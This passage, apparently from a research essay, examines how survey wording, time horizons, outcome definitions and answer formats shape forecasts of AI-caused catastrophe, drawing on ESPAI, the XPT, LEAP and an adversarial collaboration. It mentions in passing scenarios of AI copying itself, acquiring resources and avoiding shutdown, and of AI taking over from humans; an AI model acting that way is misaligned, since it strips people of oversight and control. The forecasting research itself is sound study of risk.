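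Later research supports the general point. *Narrative visualizations* (Fansher, Walls and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and reports that people underestimate accumulating risks on average. That average may combine many people who underestimate the total badly with others who overestimate it slightly. People also tend to find the correct total implausible, so telling them the answer may only make them distrust the data. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, a study of how people steer through storms in a simulated flight, concludes from earlier research that people probably can't estimate accumulated risk accurately without help.

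AI experts have the mathematical skill to account for the length of the period, but they have to do the calculation. A risk of 0.07% a year is easy to dismiss, but it adds up to about 5% by 2100. An expert who judges each date intuitively could therefore give a figure for 2100 that is lower than their own beliefs about the yearly risk imply.

### AI researchers with and without a time limit

The most direct test among AI researchers comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts. Grace and colleagues reported its 2023 results. The organisers wrote to researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 15% of the people contacted replied, according to AI Impacts. The invitation didn't mention risk. The organisers had also tested the questions on people who thought aloud as they answered, according to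 AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

The survey randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause this, with no time limit. Another added the words "within the next 100 years". The third also had no time limit but counted only cases in which humans were unable to control advanced AI. Because the assignment was random, the groups should have had similar beliefs on average.

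| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Loss of control, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

Some respondents probably took the time limit into account, but the effect was small. The medians showed no difference, but most people answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% while many individual answers change. The share who gave at least 10% was six percentage points lower with the limit, with a margin of error of about five points, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The mean was 1.8 points lower, which could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about −0.3 to 3.9 points.

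Round numbers also exaggerate the gap between the medians of 5% and 10%. When 51% of people give at least 10%, the median is 10%, and when 47% do, it can drop to 5%. But the mean was also 3.2 points higher for loss of control, more than chance would easily produce. These answers are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall, which includes other causes, such as AI helping someone build a weapon. The 2022 survey had the same reversal, with medians of 10% and 5%, although only about 150 people answered each question.

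One change of wording should have lowered the estimates but instead raised the mean, and the increase was larger than the reduction from the 100-year limit. With wording effects that large, even a real response to the time limit would be hard to measure precisely.

### Neglect, or a belief about timing

Respondents gave similar answers with and without the time limit, so they may have ignored it. The idea that AI might end humanity is vivid enough to take up most of a person's attention, and each respondent had only a moment to answer.

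They could also mean that researchers expect nearly all the danger to fall within a century. Taken at face value, the mean estimates put about 89% of the total risk in the first hundred years. This makes sense if the danger comes with the arrival of very capable AI and then passes. The same survey's combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Researchers with that timeline would expect the most dangerous period to be over well before 2123.

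The same answers would make little sense from someone who expected the risk to stay constant. A 5% risk per century would add up to about 40% over ten centuries, and to near certainty with no time limit. So respondents either expected the danger to fall or didn't think about what "no time limit" means.

The XPT offers some evidence that experts expect most of the danger to come this century. Assuming AGI by 2070, about six-sevenths of the extinction risk its experts estimated up to 2200 falls before 2100. Its superforecasters placed only a third of their risk before 2100, so the belief that the danger ends this century is far from universal.

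ESPAI's 2047 date is for machines being able to do every task. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines could do every occupation, the combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. On that timeline, roughly half of the danger from full automation would come after the 100-year limit, so the answers to the two extinction questions should have been clearly different.

Respondents who saw no time limit may also have assumed one. Many may have pictured the next several decades when they read about "future AI advances". They would then have answered almost the same question as the group with the limit, so similar answers would not show that people ignored the length of the period. Comparing 10 years with 100 would be a much stronger test than comparing a long period with an unlimited one, because a forecaster who expects human-level AI around 2047 should give a far lower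 figure for 10 years.

The ESPAI result is weak evidence that respondents ignored the length of the period. A belief about timing explains the similar medians about as well, and it would also produce roughly the modest drop in the other measures.

AI Impacts argues that if researchers put the risk at 5% within a century, they must put the risk over all time at 5% or more. That conclusion holds even if respondents ignored the time limit, because their 5% would then be an estimate for all time. But the 5% can be read as a forecast for the century only if they noticed the limit.

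### One date or several

ESPAI compared separate groups, while the XPT and LEAP asked the same people about several dates. The two designs can give different results even when respondents have the same beliefs.

Someone asked only about 2050 may treat it as the distant future, and someone asked only about 2100 may do the same. Both may give 5%. If either saw the two dates together, they would probably realise that the longer period should have a higher estimate. Asking separate groups about each date can therefore hide that people understand this but don't think to apply it.

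Tetlock gives the example of someone who assigns the same probability to being paralysed in a car accident in the next week as in the next year. Seeing the two answers side by side, that person would have to doubt their own judgment. When the equal answers come from separate groups, each asked about one period, no one has contradicted themselves or had the chance to notice the problem.

Asking separate groups also makes small differences hard to detect, because people disagree widely about AI risk. In ESPAI, answers to the extinction questions had a standard deviation of over 20 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.8 points, the survey would have needed about 2,500 people in each group. If the same people answered both questions, with a correlation of 0.9 between their answers, about 250 people in total would be enough, because each person's general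 level of worry would affect both answers similarly.

AI researchers do respond to the length of a period in other parts of ESPAI. Grace and colleagues asked about the pace of technological progress after machines could outperform people at every task. The median chance of an explosive increase was 20% two years after that point and 80% thirty years after it. Nearly the same number of people answered for each period (298 and 297), so they were probably the same people. These questions weren't about extinction, but the answers strongly suggest that AI researchers can take time into account.

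Asking about several dates together creates a different problem, because someone who sees 2030, 2050 and 2100 in a row can guess that the researchers expect three different answers. They may give a neat rising series, such as 1%, 3% and 10%, with little thought about what would happen in each period. The order of the numbers would be logical, but the gaps between them would come partly from the layout of the question. A steep curve from a panel that saw all the dates can therefore exaggerate how much its members believe the risk changes.

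The two designs tend to err in opposite directions, so using both would give a useful range. The XPT superforecasters' estimates for nuclear catastrophe imply a nearly constant hazard, which suggests that people who see several dates don't always spread out their answers as far as they can. Separate groups might have given flatter estimates for the same risk.

### Splitting a period into parts

The way a question divides up the future can also change the total. Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, starts from the idea that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description brings some evidence to mind, and the theory calls the strength of that evidence its support. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

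P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Here *s* is the support for each description. If "a catastrophe by 2100" has a support of 5 and "no catastrophe" has a support of 95, the person says 5%. A more detailed description of the same event can bring more possibilities to mind, which raises its support and so the person's estimate. Judging the parts one at a time and adding the results can raise the total further.

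This may explain why ESPAI respondents gave higher estimates for loss of control. "Future AI advances" covers more ways to go extinct, but "human inability to control" AI describes a more specific scenario. In a similar example from Tetlock, one group judges the chance of a flood in North America that kills at least a thousand people in the next thirty years, and another judges the chance of such a flood caused by an earthquake that collapses a dam. The second event is less likely, but many people find the detailed story more convincing, and because each group sees only one question, neither can notice that the first event includes the second.

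Dividing a long period into shorter ones can have the same effect. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. If asked instead about four periods of about twenty years each, they might think of a different danger in each one, such as an engineered pandemic in the 2030s or a war between automated armies in the 2060s. If they gave 3% for each period, assuming no earlier catastrophe, the total would be 11.5%, even though their beliefs about AI might not have changed.

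Tetlock warns that detailed scenarios can lead people to give too much probability to too many outcomes, so that the total exceeds 100%. Any method that builds a long-range forecast out of shorter ones runs this risk. The error would raise the estimate for 2100, whereas ignoring the length of the period would lower it.

Listing the parts can also lower people's estimate of the total. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) gives an example in which people learn that a flea bite carries a 58% chance of infection. The infection seems less likely to them if they also learn that 10% of people get it from one kind of flea, 8% from another, and so on. Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor found this effect in 13 experiments.

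The results differ because people in the typical support theory experiment judge each part themselves, whereas people in the flea example see small percentages supplied by someone else and then judge the whole. Those small numbers seem to lower their estimate. Experts asked for a separate probability for each decade might therefore give a high total, while experts shown a hazard of 0.1% a year and then asked about the century might give a low one.

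### How much neglect could flatten the AI risk curves

The Assad experiment gives a rough idea of how flat the AI curves would be if experts neglected the horizon to the same degree. When the period doubled, the superforecasters' estimate rose by a factor of 1.6 and the ordinary forecasters' by a factor of 1.025. In LEAP, the period ending in 2100 is about four doublings longer than the one ending in 2030. The table applies these two factors to each panel's actual median for 2030.

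| Panel | Actual 2030 estimate | 2100, at ordinary forecasters' sensitivity | 2100, at superforecasters' sensitivity | Actual 2100 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 0.3% | 0.33% | 2% | 5% |
| XPT AI experts | 0.35% | 0.38% | 1.6% | 12% |

Both panels' estimates rise much more than either factor predicts, so most of their members can't have ignored the dates the way ordinary forecasters did with Assad. The comparison is rough, because forecasts about one regime over a few months may not tell us much about forecasts of AI development over decades, and the panelists saw several dates. Still, ignoring the dates is a poor explanation for why AI risk estimates change so much with the horizon.

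Ignoring the length of the period could still be one reason why the LEAP experts' hazard looks nearly constant. If so, correcting the error might lead them to lower their 0.3% estimate for 2030 rather than raise their 5% estimate for 2100.

LEAP could test this by first showing each expert one of the three dates, chosen at random, and then asking the same expert about all three. The first answers would show how much the date matters when experts see only one, and the second would show how much they adjust once they can compare dates. With about 113 experts per date and the spread assumed earlier (a factor of ten for one standard deviation), the survey could detect a difference of about 2.4 times between the first answers for any two dates. The current median for 2100 is nearly 17 times the median for 2030, so the test would easily show if most of that rise disappeared when each expert saw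 a single date.

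## How vague or shifting outcomes change long-range answers

An estimate for 2030 and one for 2100 must describe the same outcome if comparing them is to show how a risk grows. The phrase "an AI catastrophe" may cover few plausible events in the next four years but many more by the end of the century. Some of the increase between the two estimates could then come from the wording, even if forecasters pay close attention to the dates.

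### How an outcome widens with the horizon

A forecaster asked about 2030 will mostly think of successors to today's language models. By 2100, "AI" could include systems nobody has designed yet, and it makes sense to count the danger from those. But AI will probably also play a part in more disasters that have other causes. If armies, hospitals and power grids depend on AI in 2090, an AI system could easily be among the causes of a nuclear war or a pandemic.

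Long-range estimates depend heavily on the rule for deciding what AI caused. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a small group for the chance that, before 2100, AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period. An event would count only if it could not have happened without AI developments made after 2022. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a forum post in which a participant with the alias Blake gave 1.5% and pointed to that rule. Blake expected AI to become so widespread that almost any catastrophe of this size, "short of an asteroid hit", would involve it. If so, the same rule would count a larger share of catastrophes later in the century.

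LEAP's question was narrower, covering only catastrophes "directly caused by AI", but its panelists still disagreed about which catastrophes fit that description. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some argued that AI was becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others considered the main non-AI dangers substantial risks in their own right.

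In the invented example below, the total risk of catastrophe stays at 0.1% a year for 75 years, but AI plays a part in 10% of possible catastrophes in the first five years, 40% in the next 20 and 80% in the last 50.

| | After 5 years | After 25 years | After 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 0.5% | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Catastrophe counted as caused by AI | 0.05% | 0.84% | 4.6% |

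The AI estimate rises about ninetyfold and the total only fourteenfold, although no year is more dangerous than any other.

The published medians don't show estimates for other dangers shrinking as AI estimates grow, which we would expect if forecasters were merely relabelling those dangers in this way. The XPT superforecasters' total hazard rose by about 0.05 percentage points a year after 2030, somewhat more than their AI hazard did, so they seem to have added the AI risk on top of the others. In LEAP, the risk from other causes by 2100 was about 5% under both slow and rapid progress, even though AI should be involved in more of those dangers under rapid progress.

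Loose wording also doesn't reliably make estimates rise steeply with the forecast horizon. The XPT defined extinction with a precise population figure, and its superforecasters' estimates were 3,800 times as high for 2100 as for 2030. ESPAI's extinction questions were worded much more loosely, and the median answer was the same with a 100-year limit as without one.

Thresholds set in money can shift too. If prices rise by 2.5% a year, a $100 billion threshold that isn't adjusted for inflation would be worth about $55 billion in today's money by 2050. It can also be unclear which losses count. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compares questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus. A reader asked whether the questions would cover the roughly $1 trillion effect on the technology sector when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek went viral. Two of them didn't explicitly exclude it,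 although their writers probably had more direct harm in mind. One of those two runs until 2070, which leaves time for many more such market shocks.

### The adversarial collaboration

The question about 60% of humanity came from an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, after months of discussion in the XPT had failed to bring people's views on AI together. In this kind of project, opponents learn to summarise each other's views fairly and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

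Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. They began looking for this second group by taking recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

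Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs by video every two weeks. Together they looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100.

The definition of existential catastrophe was strict. It covered only extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that kept either world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public, not to their opponents' arguments.

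The best crux was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

One sceptic changed their estimate twice, partly because of the definition, although the question and its date stayed the same. They raised it from 0.1% to 0.3% after noticing, among other things, that a disaster this century could count even if extinction followed only in 2120 or 2220. They then cut it to 0.2%, partly because they worked out that an economy below $1 trillion would mean at least 85% of the population had died.

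At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction caused by AI, a fall in the population to less than half its 2023 level, and very low well-being. Very low meant that the median country scored below 4 out of 10 on the scale used by the World Happiness Report, compared with a recent score of about 5.7. The sceptics put the probability of these outcomes over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

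The sceptics' 30% is 250 times their estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100. Both the outcome and the horizon changed between the two questions, so either could explain the increase. The increase therefore doesn't show that the sceptics feared much the same thing as the concerned group but expected it later.

### Separating the definition from the horizon

The full report partly separates the two, because the survey also covered the wider set of outcomes before 2100.

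| Outcome | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Any of the wider set of bad outcomes before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Any of the wider set over 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Widening the outcome while keeping the date at 2100 multiplies the sceptics' median by about 63. Extending the horizon to a thousand years then multiplies it by another four. The wider definition therefore has a much larger proportional effect, but the longer horizon adds more percentage points (22, compared with about 7).

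The gap between the groups changes in the same way. With the wider definition, the ratio of the concerned group's median for 2100 to the sceptics' falls from about 170 to less than five. But the gap in percentage points grows from 20 to 27, and shrinks to 10 only when the horizon is extended.

The split also depends on changing the definition before the horizon. The survey didn't include existential catastrophe over a thousand years. If the sceptics had put that at 10%, the longer horizon would have multiplied their estimate by 83 and the wider definition by only three. An answer that high is possible. One sceptic, under the alias James, said that their view of existential risk from AI would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

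The groups also feared different outcomes within the wider set, which their totals don't show. The sceptics' median was 4% for very low well-being caused by people misusing AI this century, and 2.5% for very low well-being that nobody intended. They gave 1% to AI halving the population without causing extinction, and no more than 0.03% to any of three routes to extinction. Low well-being therefore accounts for most of their 7.6% total. The concerned group gave lower figures than the sceptics for both kinds of low well-being. Its highest figure for a bad outcome was 12%, for AI intentionally causing extinction.

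The horizon also affects estimates of low well-being differently from estimates of existential catastrophe. A collapse had to last a million years to count, but the survey gave no minimum duration for low well-being. One terrible decade might be enough, and a thousand years contains far more decades in which that could happen than the rest of this century.

For the wider set, the sceptics gave 7.6% before 2100, 12% between 2100 and 2200, and 20% between 2200 and 3023. This is about 0.10 percentage points a year this century, 0.12 in the next and 0.02 after that, so their high total comes mainly from a modest yearly risk over a very long time. The concerned group gave 35%, 3% and 1% for the same periods, which would fit an expectation that the arrival of powerful AI will determine whether these outcomes happen.

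These figures are median answers to separate questions, so the answers for the shorter periods don't have to add up to the answer for the whole thousand years. The sceptics' answers for the three periods add up to almost 40%, ten points more than their answer for the whole. A bad outcome could also occur in more than one period, so adding the answers can count it more than once.

### Powerful AI and AI in charge

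The two groups agreed that "powerful AI" would probably exist by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. "Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed by centuries about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

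Several sceptics expected that important tasks would still need humans and that robots would lag behind AI's cognitive abilities. The sceptics' median forecast was a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

Both milestones might count as "advanced AI" in a loosely worded survey. By 2100, AI would have been in charge for 55 years on the concerned group's median date, but would still be 350 years from taking charge on the sceptics' date. If a survey asked both groups how dangerous advanced AI would be in 2100, a sceptic might picture a very capable tool, while a concerned participant might picture AI that rules the world.

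Some of the 405-year difference may come from the wording. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people deferred to AI advisers that truly represented their interests, or if people gradually enhanced themselves until they became artificial intelligences. Borderline cases like these could decide the answer for 2450, though they hardly matter for a forecast about 2030. Some participants also didn't consider displacement necessarily bad.

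### How far the threshold moves an answer

LEAP gives the clearest comparison of two outcomes at the same horizon, because the same experts judged both in the same weeks. For 2050, their median estimate was 62% for the smaller harm event (50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) and 2% for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. That 31-fold difference is larger than the effect of moving the catastrophe question from 2030 to 2100, which raised the estimate about 17-fold.

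Panelists most often expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave a median estimate of 70% for this event, higher than the experts' median, while the public's was 35%. In the XPT, superforecasters had given much lower estimates than AI experts for catastrophe and extinction. They seem to doubt that the harm would become that severe more than they doubt that AI would do serious harm at all.

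*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts, shows how a broad threshold can affect estimates over a short horizon. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own, with three rounds between September and November 2025. According to MIT FutureTech, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to indicate how likely each AI risk was to cause each level over the next five years.

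MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines catastrophic harm as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms or privacy. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies added no new safeguards. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for the concentration of power and 12.8% for false information.

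The experts' 12.8% for false information probably reflects expected damage to democracy rather than a million deaths. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the different kinds of catastrophic harm may not be equally bad. For example, lasting authoritarian rule might belong in the same category as 100 million deaths rather than one million. The researchers had also raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because some risks already caused more damage than that in a year.

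Even $100 billion in losses may not require a disaster. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. If AI progress is slow, LEAP's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031, which would add up to well over $100 billion in five years. An expert who blamed AI for most of those losses and counted them together could call the total catastrophic without expecting any single disaster. LEAP's question about smaller harms required the harm to come from one event, so gradual losses from ordinary fraud would not count.

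The LEAP experts' answers about when the smaller event would happen imply roughly a 16% chance that it happens by 2031 (62% multiplied by 25%). That is within the range of the Delphi estimates and about 50 times the panel's 0.3% for a catastrophe by 2030. A lower threshold can therefore explain most of the difference between the two studies' estimates.

Some of the gap has other causes. The Delphi figures are means, not medians, and the experts rated only the risks they knew well. When they assumed practical, cost-effective safeguards, the average for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. That is still 40 times LEAP's figure, even though LEAP's figure covers every kind of AI risk. The Delphi figures also can't be added together, because the risks overlap and the researchers didn't ask for the chance that at least one would become catastrophic.

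### What a precise definition leaves out

A fixed death toll makes forecasts easier to compare, but it can exclude some of what people fear most. Bales (2025), following the philosopher Toby Ord, also counts a permanent, dystopian dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. Under the adversarial collaboration's definition, a dictatorship with a working economy would not count, however long it lasted. An AI that seized control of the world and left a billion people alive would not count either. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are bad.

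This affected at least one of the project's forecasts. A concerned participant lowered their estimate of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55% after giving more weight, now 10%, to futures in which AI takes over but people survive, at least for a while. The definition didn't count those futures, so the lower figure makes the participant look more optimistic than they were. The reader who questioned the word "displaced" thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

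The concerned group as a whole seems to have expected mass death in most of the bad futures it was asked about. Its median probability that more than 60% of people would die was 32%, close to its 35% for the wider set of bad outcomes. But that set didn't include a loss of control that left people alive and reasonably content. A participant who expected AI to rule over a happy population would have had to count that future as one of the good outcomes, such as well-being above 8 out of 10, which the concerned group gave 38%.

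If a question counts only deaths and leaves out loss of control, estimates could also rise less steeply with the forecast horizon than people's actual concern does. A gradual transfer of power would probably take longer than an attack, so the question may miss more of the outcomes people fear by 2100 than by 2030. A loose rule about what AI "caused" makes estimates rise more steeply, because more events satisfy it as AI spreads.

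Forecasters could give separate estimates for mass death and for permanent loss of control at each date. The question about loss of control would be hard to write, because in 2050 nobody could be sure that the loss was permanent. The collaboration's definition of collapse had the same problem, since confirming such a collapse would take a million years.

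## How question format and response scale shape the numbers

Two surveys can define the same outcome, cover the same years and still get different estimates because their answer formats differ. Respondents may have to give a percentage, name a year, give odds or divide 100 points among several outcomes.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues gave each person one of two formats for every timing question. In the fixed-years format, respondents usually gave the chance of a milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years. In the fixed-probabilities format, they gave the number of years until that chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

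For machines that could do every task, the 50% point was 34 years away when the question fixed the years and 17 years away when it fixed the probabilities. That gap is larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the combined forecast moved 13 years earlier after the release of ChatGPT. Fixed years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports the same effect among non-experts, who were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and answered questions about AI during preparations for the 2016 survey.

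*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), a later survey on a different subject, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would be able to experience the world from its own point of view. Curves fitted to each person's answers showed no significant difference between the formats in the median forecasts (p = 0.88).

That test compared the middle of the curves, but the researchers' raw answers differ between the two formats towards the end of the century. With fixed years, their medians were 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. With fixed probabilities, they put the 10% point at 2030, the 50% point at 2050 and the 90% point at 2100. A straight line between the 2030 and 2050 answers gives about 18% by 2034. The probability therefore grows about fivefold from 2034 to 2100 with fixed probabilities, but less than threefold with fixed years.

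This difference may be partly because respondents in the fixed-probabilities group could not answer "never". Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will ever have experiences cannot truthfully name a year by which the chance reaches 90%. On a separate question, the researchers gave an average chance of 29% that AI would never have experiences.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 170 experts, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked for the years in which human-level AI would reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and let respondents answer "never". Only 1% did so for the 10% chance, but 16.5% did for the 90% chance. The averages left out the "never" answers, so the median year of 2075 for a 90% chance describes only people who thought the chance would get that high.

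This problem would be far worse in a survey about catastrophe. LEAP's median expert puts the risk at 5% by 2100, so most of the panel would have no year to give if asked when the risk will reach 50%. Researchers could instead ask when it will reach 0.5%, 1% and 5%, but the XPT, LEAP and AIRO all ask for the risk by fixed years.

Fixed probabilities may be the more reliable format for other kinds of question. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, had 1,147 people predict quantities such as the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble. The correlation between people's accuracy in one survey and in a later one was 0.58 when they gave values for fixed probabilities, and 0.26 when they gave probabilities for fixed ranges. But some people found the fixed-probabilities format confusing and gave answers out of order. The results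 also concern how consistently a format identifies good forecasters, and a format that does this well could still make everyone's dates too early.

### What a longer wait does to a risk curve

Under the arrival-time model, a question format that makes AGI seem further away lowers near-term risk estimates more than long-term ones. The next table shows how much, using invented forecasts dated to the end of 2023. Every forecaster expects a 5% chance of catastrophe soon after AGI arrives. The steady timeline gives AGI the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. The peaked timeline is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2030.

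| Timeline | Median wait | Risk by 2030 | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 | Rise, 2030 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 17 years | 1.2% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 4-fold |
| Steady | 34 years | 0.7% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 6-fold |
| Peaked | 17 years | 0.5% | 3.7% | 4.9% | 10-fold |
| Peaked, every wait doubled | 34 years | 0.06% | 1.8% | 4.4% | About 80-fold |

Doubling the wait makes the rise 1.5 times as large on the steady timeline and eight times as large on the peaked one, because the peaked timeline already makes an early arrival unlikely. A difference in format could therefore produce rises as different as those of LEAP and the XPT's AI experts, even if everyone agreed about the danger of AGI. Both studies used fixed years. If that format also makes forecasters picture a later arrival when they think about risk, both studies' curves may be too steep.

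The calculation assumes that every wait doubles, but Grace and colleagues reported the doubling only for the 50% point. Dreksler and colleagues' results suggest instead that asking about fixed years gives similar or higher probabilities for early dates and lower ones for late dates, which would flatten the risk curve.

The format could also affect forecasts of catastrophe directly instead of through beliefs about AGI. Suppose that asking for the year when risk reaches a given probability halved every waiting time in the LEAP curve. The median risk by 2030 would rise from 0.3% to about 0.7%, and the median risk by 2050 would rise from 2% to about 3.5%. Both figures roughly double, so the curve's shape hardly changes, because the risk grows almost in proportion to time instead of leveling off as the chance of AGI does.

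### All tasks and all occupations

ESPAI's largest wording effect comes from whether the question is about tasks or occupations. Its combined forecasts give a 50% chance of automating every task by 2047, but reach 50% for every occupation only in 2116, almost seventy years later. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. If respondents took the two questions to mean the same thing, the gap is a framing effect, but they may have seen a real difference between tasks and jobs. Only the question about tasks also included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents gave automation dates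 for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named a job they expected to be among the last automated and gave a date for it.

Those earlier answers may have pushed the final date back. Someone who has just said that machines will take a century to replace priests can hardly say that they will replace everyone in thirty years. People who answer only the question about tasks may never think of such a difficult case. If so, the later date could reflect more careful thought, or respondents could have given too much weight to one unusual job.

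For a forecaster who expects a 5% chance of catastrophe after full automation, the risk by a given year depends heavily on whether the question asks about tasks or occupations. On the combined forecast for tasks, the risk reaches 0.5% by 2027 and 2.5% by 2047. On the one for occupations, it reaches 0.5% by 2037 and is still below 2.5% in 2100. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two forecasts into a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range is probably a better summary of what the researchers believe than either median year.

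### Small chances on a percentage scale

Percentages work badly for very small risks, and most people's estimates of AI catastrophe are smallest for the nearest dates. If LEAP had accepted only whole numbers, an expert who believed the risk was 0.3% by 2030 and 5% by 2100 would have had to enter 0% or 1% for 2030. Entering 0% would record no near-term risk. Entering 1%, because the event isn't impossible, would show a fivefold rise by 2100 instead of a seventeenfold one.

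Coarse scales also lose information. In an email published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Barbara Mellers wrote that limiting geopolitical forecasters to a few categories makes their forecasts less accurate and discards the beliefs of the most accurate and thoughtful people. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman added that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, such as mass atrocities.

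Response scales that allow decimals can still distort low estimates. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews research finding that people tend to overestimate rare events and avoid answers close to 0% or 100%. One cause is the limit at each end of the scale. Someone whose considered estimate is 0.3% can err by several percentage points only upward, while someone at 5% can err by that much in either direction. Careless answers would therefore raise the average for 2030 by a larger factor than the average for 2100, making the relative increase between the two dates look too small.

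### Percentages and odds

The largest format effect appeared in a survey of the public that the XPT's organisers ran alongside the tournament. The 912 respondents were college graduates, largely from the UK and US, according to a post by Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute. When asked for percentages, they gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures were between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

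The organisers then showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands on tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning over a lifetime, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which was 600,000 times lower than their earlier estimate for AI.

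The organisers changed the response scale and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The examples may also have suggested what kind of answer to give. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that in a follow-up without the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have been badly calibrated, or only wanted to say that the risk was very low. For them, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million would be a real estimate.

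Karger gave another example of how loosely people use percentages. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, told interviewers she was an optimist about human extinction from AI and, as Karger recalled, put the chance at about 15%.

Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, doubts that this problem undermines the survey's median of 5%. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she argues that someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also answered 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those were all failed attempts to express a tiny number. She knows of only one study that found the effect, calls its result extreme and surprising, and notes that the lower answers may not be more reliable. If considering a few rare events were enough to lower people's estimates, respondents who had thought most about advanced AI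 should have given lower ones, but in ESPAI their estimates were similar or somewhat higher.

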